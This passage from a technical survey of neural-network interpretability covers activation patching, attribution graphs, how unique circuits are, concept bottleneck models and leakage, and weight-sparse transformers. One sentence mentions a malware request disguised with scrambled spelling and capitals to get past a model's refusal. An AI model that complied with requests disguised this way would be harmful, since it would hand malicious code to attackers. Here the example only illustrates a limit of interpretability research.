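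Anthropic also describes two practical problems: even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of them concern syntax or word choice. One experimental remedy averages the model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the autoencoder. For example, when a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

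Averaged features lose details such as particular phrases. When a language model acting as judge had to match sets of features to the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary features and 74% with averaged ones. But when it had to choose which set described a turn more completely, it preferred the averaged features 77% of the time. Averaged features are a better way to decide where to look than a list of thousands of tokens, but the judge compared them with the text of the conversation, so a high score doesn't show that the model being explained used them.

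## Following a computation step by step

The features active on a prompt show what information a model has represented, but not how it got from one piece of information to the next. Suppose features for Texas and for state capitals are active just before a model answers "Austin" to a question about Dallas. The model may have worked out the state first and then its capital, or it may associate Dallas directly with Austin. Researchers have to follow the links between parts of the model to tell which happened.

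A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) defines it practically, as a small set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks. They are connected through the residual stream, so any component can influence any later one, which makes it hard to find the few connections that matter.

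### Activation patching

The basic tool for this is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and save every activation.
2. Run it on an altered prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one, let the rest of the model continue as normal, and measure how much of the original answer returns.

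The measurement needs a score. Here it could be how strongly the model prefers "Austin" to "Denver", which is wrong for both prompts. Say the score is 4 on the original prompt, 0 on the altered prompt and 3 after patching one attention head. Then

restored = (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 75%

So this head's output carries much of what the model needs to get from Dallas to Austin. The 75% doesn't show what that information is, because the score would rise whether the head passes on "Dallas", "Texas" or "Austin" itself. The percentages for different components also don't have to add up to 100%. If the same information passes through three components in a row, patching any one could restore nearly everything.

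Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting an altered activation into the original run. This tests whether the model needs the component, while the first direction tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer. The two tests can disagree if two heads carry the same information. Altering one head may then leave the answer unchanged, even though restoring either would bring back the answer in the first test.

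The result of an intervention also depends on the replacement value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the selected neurons their values from other capital questions hardly changed the preference, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons to be on, but there was no sign that they held anything about particular capitals, such as Paris or Stockholm. The zeroing result alone would have looked like evidence of a circuit for capitals. Many of the switching-off experiments in earlier sections used zeros, so they could mislead in the same way.

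Testing components by hand is slow, so automated methods now do much of the searching. One method, ACDC, removes connections whose replacement has little effect on the output and keeps the rest as the circuit. To check the result, researchers run the circuit without the rest of the model's normal activity. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of the selected components, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

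### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLP blocks each do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of them is hard to read. In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which builds circuits from features instead. Its first step is to make a replacement model that is easier to read than the original.

The stand-in uses a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. This lets it replace the block. In Anthropic's version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

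The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. A smaller one, for an 18-layer research model, had an error of about 11.5%. The researchers then replaced all of the research model's MLP blocks with features. On test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time.

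A stand-in model that gives a different answer half the time can't explain the original model's answers, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, at their values in the original model. The corrected output matches the original exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms guarantee the match.

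The corrections also make the links between features simple to calculate. The strength of a link is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight between the two features, and the links into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has links from a "Texas" feature, with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, and from a "say a capital" feature, with an activation of 1 and a weight of 2. If an error term contributes −0.5, the total input is 3 + 2 − 0.5 = 4.5, and the "Texas" feature contributes the most. Calculating every link for a prompt gives an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer. Error terms have links going out but none coming in, so nobody can trace the computation back past them.

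Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning algorithm keeps the features and links that most influence the answer, directly or indirectly. The pruned graph typically has about a tenth of the nodes (the features, error terms and words) and explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand and publish diagrams of the groups.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

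*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features together then activated "say Austin". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

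All of this describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested it on the real model by suppressing one group of features at a time. They had set the groups and their labels beforehand. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named a different state's capital. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital. Finally, when they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

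The last result is the most convincing, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not by itself explain why the model names California's capital. The result shows that the later steps can take a state and find its capital, but not how much the ordinary answer depends on this route and how much on the memorised link.

The effects on other features are weaker evidence because the researchers hold the altered activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects before that layer will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the model's answers. In a broader test on pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence a graph predicted and the effect they measured. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse over many layers.

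Arithmetic gave a less clear result. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path computing the last digit while others estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for the 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91. The separate paths seem to be real, since suppressing features could change the last digit without much affecting the size, but they don't predict every answer.

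### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are successes they selected. One of the best known is planning ahead for a rhyme, but they found features for the planned word in only about half the poems they investigated.

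Many failures come from fixing the attention patterns. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph links the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct.

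Error terms can hide the computation too. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious gap in understanding a model's behaviour on unusual inputs.

The stand-in can also be easier to read because it computes differently from the original model. On an analogy between capitals and countries, transcoders that worked one layer at a time produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. This spares the reader much repetition, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it could also remove a real interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other from layer to layer.

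### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if a circuit reproduces a behaviour and passes its tests, another circuit might do so equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this identifiability objection on networks small enough to check exhaustively.

One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

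One neuron can have more than one reading. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 1.5. Later neurons rule out some readings because the whole circuit has to make sense, but many remain. With five neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 910,000 readings, and no network of any size had exactly one.

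Interventions didn't show which algorithm the network used. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched the same network for activations that corresponded to each algorithm's intermediate values. A match counted only if changing the activations always had the same effect as changing the values in the algorithm. Both algorithms met this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

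Méloux and colleagues accept that these are toy networks, but they want someone to show why the problem would go away in larger ones. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, they studied a standard task in which the model reads a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John". They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits got every example right, but they shared only 96 connections, out of 1,158 in one and 1,289 in the other.

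The two circuits are less independent than this suggests. Removing the first one's connections from the full model cut accuracy to 46%, about as good as guessing, even though almost 1,200 of the second one's connections remained. A few shared connections seem to account for much of the accuracy, since 11 that recurred across many circuits gave over 90% accuracy by themselves. But even the three most important of these were not essential. When Chen and colleagues treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three.

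Another reply is that circuits with different parts may do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small networks to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. This is good evidence that circuits with different connections can share a mechanism, though the study covers one simple task thoroughly and a second only briefly. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) assumes that a behaviour need not have a unique explanation, and concludes that circuit-level evidence doesn't hold up under reasonable changes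 to the analysis.

Some philosophers and researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the assumption that every network has one true decomposition, and defends using several models for different purposes. This works well for descriptions at different levels of detail, which can all be true, but less well for the XOR results, where the rival explanations are at the same level and disagree about what a particular neuron computes. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, a researcher who claims to have found the algorithm a network actually uses still needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

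In practice, the objection weakens claims about particular parts more than claims about steps. Goodfire, Cammarata's company, recently gave an example from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". To reach that answer, the model first had to identify Simba. The company used an attribution graph to find 18 relevant neurons, and removing them changed the answer to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons.

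Yavuz ran a similar experiment on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, testing all 4,096 combinations of 12 selected neurons for each question. Copying in activations from the first half of the question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each do this alone. This happened mostly when the model was unsure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results.

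So a group of neurons can matter even if other groups could play the same role. This also applies to the Dallas experiments. They support the claim that the model has a step that represents the state, and "Sacramento" would be hard to explain without one, but they don't show that only the features in the published diagram could fill that role. Arora and colleagues found the intermediate steps of a similar city, state and capital task in small sets of neurons without using a transcoder, which is some evidence that the step is not a product of the transcoder.

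Researchers also want to use circuits to change one behaviour without affecting others, and their success depends heavily on the kind of parts that make up the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task, but removing them harmed other tasks as much as the task itself. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. *CIRCUS* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to repeat the search under many settings and keep the parts that recur, but this has been tested only on short factual prompts in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

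### Reading unspoken steps

It is also possible to look for intermediate steps without picking out a circuit. A 2026 paper on Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, does this with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream would affect the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average these tables over 1,000 prompts to get a single table, J. For an activation h, the lens then gives every word in the vocabulary a score:

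scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here "norm" is a rescaling step, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into predictions. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activation would tend to make the model output at some point, averaged over many contexts. Averaging captures a general tendency to output a word, not only how the activation is used in one prompt.

When the researchers asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. They can also swap the amounts of two words in an activation, leaving the rest unchanged, and check whether the answer changes to match. According to Anthropic, these representations affect how well the model does on reasoning tasks, and the same one can serve several purposes. For example, the model can use "France" to find the country's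 capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed all such representations, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare this to a theory from neuroscience in which the brain puts a small amount of information in a shared "workspace" that many processes can read.

The lens produces words directly, so nobody has to label features by hand, and it avoids a transcoder's reconstruction errors. But it shows only intermediate results, not how they are connected. For example, it could show "Texas" on the way to "Austin", but not which parts of the model produced "Texas" from "Dallas". It also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the workspace. If a word doesn't appear, the model may still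 have carried out the corresponding step in a form the lens can't read.

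## Building networks with readable internal parts

Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs all work on networks that nobody designed to be readable. Deep explanation in the strict sense changes the network itself so that its parts have known functions from the start. This should make explaining easier, because nobody has to discover what the parts mean. But training only rewards what the loss function measures, so a part can still learn to do something other than its intended function.

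### A visible sequence of steps

The Berkeley team in DARPA's programme wanted systems that people could understand from their structure. Gunning and Aha trace this idea to a neural module network by Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, which answers questions about pictures. Its parts are modules, small networks with names such as "find" and "count", and it assembles them differently for each question. One of the questions was "How many other things are there of the same size as the matte ball?" The system answers it in five steps:

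1. A network that processes the question word by word predicts a layout, count(relocate(find())), which runs from the inside out.
2. For each module, the same network picks out the relevant words, such as "matte ball" for "find" and "size" for "relocate".
3. "Find" produces an attention map, a grid of numbers that should be high where the matte ball is.
4. "Relocate" turns this into a map of the other objects of that size.
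5. "Count" turns the second map into a number.

A person can read the layout and look at the map after each step. Some modules are simple enough to compute by hand. The "and" module, for example, takes the smaller of two maps' values at each position. If one map scores three objects 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for being a ball, and another scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 for being red, "and" gives 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, so only the first object counts as a red ball.

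The choice of layout is discrete, so gradients can't pass through it. Hu and colleagues therefore trained the system to imitate layouts derived from hand-written rules, then let it try other layouts and rewarded the ones that led to right answers. They tested the system on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects with questions that take several steps to answer. It got 83.7% right, compared with 68.5% for the best network without modules. Without the imitation stage it got 69.0%, so most of the advantage depended on people supplying sensible layouts.

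Hu and colleagues did not restrict what each module could learn. In one of their examples, a "find" module that was meant to locate a metallic red thing also used the word "right" from the question. A later step was going to look to the right of that object, so it apparently helped to search the left half of the picture. Because of this shortcut, "find the metallic red thing" does not fully describe what the module did.

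### When modules don't do what their names say

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how common this is. Their network had to judge whether a sentence was true of two photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the layout counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and checks that the numbers are equal. In 536 examples, people drew boxes around the objects that each module should select. The faithfulness score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a module selects most of the right objects and few wrong ones. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the software that proposed objects to the modules missed some.

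| Version of the network | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| no modules | 71.7% | not applicable |
| flexible "count" module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| restricted "count" module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| restricted "count", with earlier training on finding objects | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| the same, with each module limited to its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible "count" module had access to the visual details of each object, so it could find objects itself, and training did little to make "find" work properly. In one case, "find" gave meaningless values for most of the objects, yet "count" still produced the right answer, three. The last row deals with a different leak, which arises because a modern language network's representation of each word also carries information about the words around it. When asked to find llamas, one version selected none, presumably because the sentence also contained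 "eating" and no llama in the picture was eating.

These fixes lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and the modules still reached only about half of the possible faithfulness score. But for questions about paragraphs of text, training some modules on their intermediate outputs made them more faithful and slightly improved the answers. It also helped with unfamiliar questions, raising the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when the network was trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums. With photographs, however, the least faithful version tended to do best on unfamiliar questions, so greater faithfulness doesn't reliably improve generalisation.

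### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen, then makes its decision from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for deep networks. Its examples were grading arthritis in knee x-rays from 10 concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and identifying 200 species of bird from 112 features, such as wing colour.

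If x is the input, a network g predicts the concept scores and a second network f turns them into the answer:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

Almost any network can be adapted in this way by giving one of its layers exactly as many neurons as there are concepts. The training data must include the correct concepts, c, as well as the correct answer, y. Joint training minimises the sum of two errors over all the examples:

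loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ × Σ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), summed over all concepts j

L_Y measures the error in the answer, L_C measures the error in a concept, and λ sets how much weight the concept error gets. Koh and colleagues also tried training the two stages separately. In sequential training, f learns from the scores that g predicts. In independent training, f learns from the correct concepts.

The main attraction is that a user can correct the model. Suppose f is a weighted sum of two concepts, a narrowed joint space with a weight of 2 and a bone spur with a weight of 3. For one x-ray, g gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.2, so the severity score is

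2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.4

A radiologist who can see a bone spur changes the second concept to 1:

2 × 0.9 + 3 × 1 = 4.8

The new score is exactly what the model would have produced if g had output those concept scores. Probes on an ordinary network don't guarantee this, and they also recovered the concepts less accurately. On the knee x-rays, their average concept error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

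Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the ones in the dataset. On a grading scale of 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, independent training gave the best results because f had learned from correct concepts. But in a jointly trained model with λ set very low, corrections made the answers slightly worse. That model's concept scores had diverged from the concepts they were named after, so the second stage handled the correct values poorly.

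### Leakage

This drift is a case of leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to score the remaining pictures for "is 4" and "is 5". The correct score was always "no", so correct scores could not distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the two scores identified digits as odd or even correctly 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

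The scores were informative because they were probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so a 9 might score 0.10 for "is 4" and a 0 might score 0.01. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the second network can learn that the higher one suggests an odd digit. It could learn this even though the first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced.

Joint training makes leakage more likely because the answer's error also shapes the concept scores. In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had scores for only two. The model reached 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a network given the correct yes-or-no values for those two concepts reached 0.875. The two concept scores had evidently picked up information about the missing concept.

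Rounding the scores to yes or no removes some of this information, but not necessarily all. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could reveal a surprising amount about a picture. Adding spare neurons for unnamed concepts didn't solve the problem either, because the named scores still carried information about other concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the answer by comparing the predicted concept with the correct one:

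I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the predicted score contains more information about the answer Y than the correct concept does, the extra information has leaked into the score. Ordinary accuracy scores can miss this. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models with similar accuracy on both concepts and answers but different amounts of leakage.

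### What the bird models were using

The bird dataset shows how serious leakage can be. Its concept labels were inconsistent, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled all crows as having black wings, including any whose wings were out of view. A network could therefore recognise the species first and then fill in that species' usual features.

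*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found early signs of something like this. It used saliency methods to check where the concept scores came from, and concluded that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Saliency maps can mislead, as earlier sections explained, but *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) supports the conclusion with better evidence.

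The audit compared the species-wide labels with what annotators had recorded for each photograph. The two agreed on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs, so a model that reported just what was visible should match the species-wide labels about 82% of the time. Koh and colleagues' models matched them about 97% of the time. Much of their apparently excellent concept accuracy must therefore have come from recognising the species.

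Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the annotators' labels for each photograph, not the picture. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, while Koh and colleagues' joint model identified about 80%. A model that relied on the named concepts could exceed 37.5%, because each photograph had a single annotator, who made mistakes, and a network can detect shades of colour or shape that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Still, the gap is too wide to assume that the named concepts explain the joint model's decisions.

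To find out where the extra information came from, the auditors restricted each concept score to a small patch of the photograph. The species accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the annotators' labels support. So most of the extra information had come from letting each score depend on the whole bird. Even the restricted models relied somewhat on the head to predict features of the body, wings and tail.

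The auditors found a more direct bypass in concept embedding models, a popular variant that gives each concept a list of numbers as well as a score. The scores alone weren't enough to reproduce the model's answers, because the lists held species information that the user never saw. Covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the scores.

A concept score that tracks the wrong thing also undermines corrections. If the score for "curved beak" really tracks the species, the second stage learns to use it as evidence about the species. A birdwatcher who looks at the beak and changes the score then supplies a number that means something different from what the model learned.

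Saralajew and colleagues accept an argument by Espinosa Zarlenga that when the list of concepts is incomplete, some leakage may be necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable. This is a good reason not to eliminate all leakage. But if some remains, a user who sees only "curved beak: 0.9" has an incomplete explanation and cannot tell what is missing.

### Removing most of the connections

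Training a weight-sparse transformer leaves each part with so few connections that people can trace them, though nobody names the parts in advance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues built these models at OpenAI and trained them on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

After every training step, the procedure keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each table and sets the rest to zero. If a table held 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2 and the limit was two, it would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. The limit at first allows every weight, then tightens gradually until the sparsest models keep about 1 in 1,000. A zeroed weight can return if later updates make it large enough. With so few connections, the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

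Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple coding tasks. They removed as many parts of the model as they could, by fixing them at their average activation, while keeping the error on the task below a set limit. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the model needed those parts to do it.

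One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 parts and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes.

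This explains why the attention head picks out the opening mark. Anthropic's attribution graphs left out this kind of step because they fixed the attention patterns. The explanation also needs no stand-in model, since the parts and connections belong to the model itself.

A second circuit provides a better test because researchers could use it to predict the model's mistakes. Python lists use square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then checking whether the average is above a threshold. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a simple one.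 Both this model and ordinary models of similar ability made that mistake. Few explanations in this field have predicted a specific failure that was then found in other networks.

The researchers hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Even so, the circuit for brackets was harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified account added another 1,217. Some neurons still served several functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

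Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as equally capable ordinary models. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve both, but Gao and colleagues had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones, so the method is not a practical way to build a leading commercial model.

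Researchers have suggested using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They edited the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. An edit on a different task had a weaker effect.

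### Language models with concept layers

Adding a concept layer to a language model takes far fewer resources, but no list of concepts covers everything a model might need to choose the next word. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the usual reason strict bottlenecks lose accuracy.

The problem is milder for classifying text. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT list a few hundred relevant concepts for each task, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews. A smaller model scored how well each text matched each concept, and the classifier learned to predict those scores and use them to classify the text. Its accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary classifier's on all four datasets, and slightly higher on two.

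Part of this accuracy came from a correction step that may lead to leakage. ChatGPT had listed the concepts separately for each class, and the researchers set a concept's training score to zero whenever the text belonged to another class. A positive review that complained about the price would therefore score zero for "overpriced". This step raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, but it built the answer into the concept labels, as species-wide labels did for the birds. The concepts still reflected the content of the reviews to some extent. When the researchers removed "overpriced", the predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about the price.

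In a model that generates text, Sun and colleagues added unnamed neurons beside the named ones. Such a model can carry all the useful information in the unnamed neurons and bypass the named ones, so they trained the unnamed neurons to keep a classifier from detecting the named concepts in them. In a test on news stories, when they turned up one concept, such as "sport", the model wrote about it 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the extra training. But the news model had only four concepts (world, sport, business and technology), which explain a story's topic but very little about its individual words. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applies a similar layer to models that generate proteins.

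The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers) from the company Guide Labs. Its team includes Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 sanity checks of saliency maps. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs called it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts and to the training data.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a Guide Labs language model with a layer of named concepts between the main network and the final step that scores each possible token. The company needed far more concepts than people could label by hand, so it extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a separate model to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. Each token's score is a sum,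 so each concept's contribution to it can be calculated exactly. Users can also strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model. The model can also represent information that fits none of the named concepts.

An exact sum is an advantage over the methods of earlier sections, which have to estimate such contributions. But it covers only the last step, not how the rest of the network computed each concept's strength, and the concept layer makes up just 4% of the parameters. The bird models also had an exact final step, yet their concept scores were misleading.

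### Does readability cost accuracy?

Gunning and Aha use a chart of learning performance against explainability to illustrate DARPA's assumption that readable models are usually less accurate. They describe an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. On the chart, neural networks have the best performance and the worst explainability, and decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, have the reverse. Gunning and Aha call the chart "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea and isn't based on measurements.

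Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, challenged this view in 2019. She argued that when data come as meaningful variables, such as a patient's age and test results, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted whether defendants would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula. She also argued that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be readable. This argument is strong for tables of data but weaker for photographs and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself and the network has to work out the useful variables.

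DARPA's position had softened by 2021, when the programme's managers looked back and reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. They reasoned that training a system to explain itself gives it extra information about the task, which can lead to better representations. They added that this may not always hold.

The designs in this section allow a more direct comparison, because researchers measured most of them against ordinary networks on the same task:

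| Design and task | Measure | Readable version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| concept bottleneck, knee x-rays | error in the grade | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| concept bottleneck, birds | wrong species | 19.9% | 17.5% |
| most faithful modules, photographs | accuracy | 68.7% | 71.7% |
| concept layer, classifying Yelp reviews | accuracy | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| concept layer, writing Yelp reviews | perplexity (lower is better) | 13.03 | 6.62 |
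| weight-sparse transformer, Python code | computing power for equal ability | 100–1,000 | 1 |

Perplexity here measures how unpredictable the generated text is to another language model. Sun and colleagues consider a gap of this size unimportant because text that isn't fluent can score around 500. However, their model did worse than the ordinary one on three of four datasets.

The knee x-rays are the clearest case of a model being made readable without losing accuracy. The bottleneck model was more accurate than the ordinary model, and needed only about a quarter of the training data to match it. The task was favourable because radiologists use the same concepts to decide the grade. Concepts can also make a model rely less on accidental patterns. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds that matched the species in training but not in testing. The ordinary model then got 62.7%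 wrong, and the joint bottleneck model got 48.2% wrong.

Other results that show little loss of accuracy are less convincing because the parts weren't doing what their names described. The module network that lost only half a point of accuracy had a faithfulness score of 0.11, and making its modules more faithful lowered its accuracy further. The bird model was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one, but it seems to have recognised species from the whole picture. An accuracy comparison is therefore informative only if someone has also checked that the readable parts match their names.

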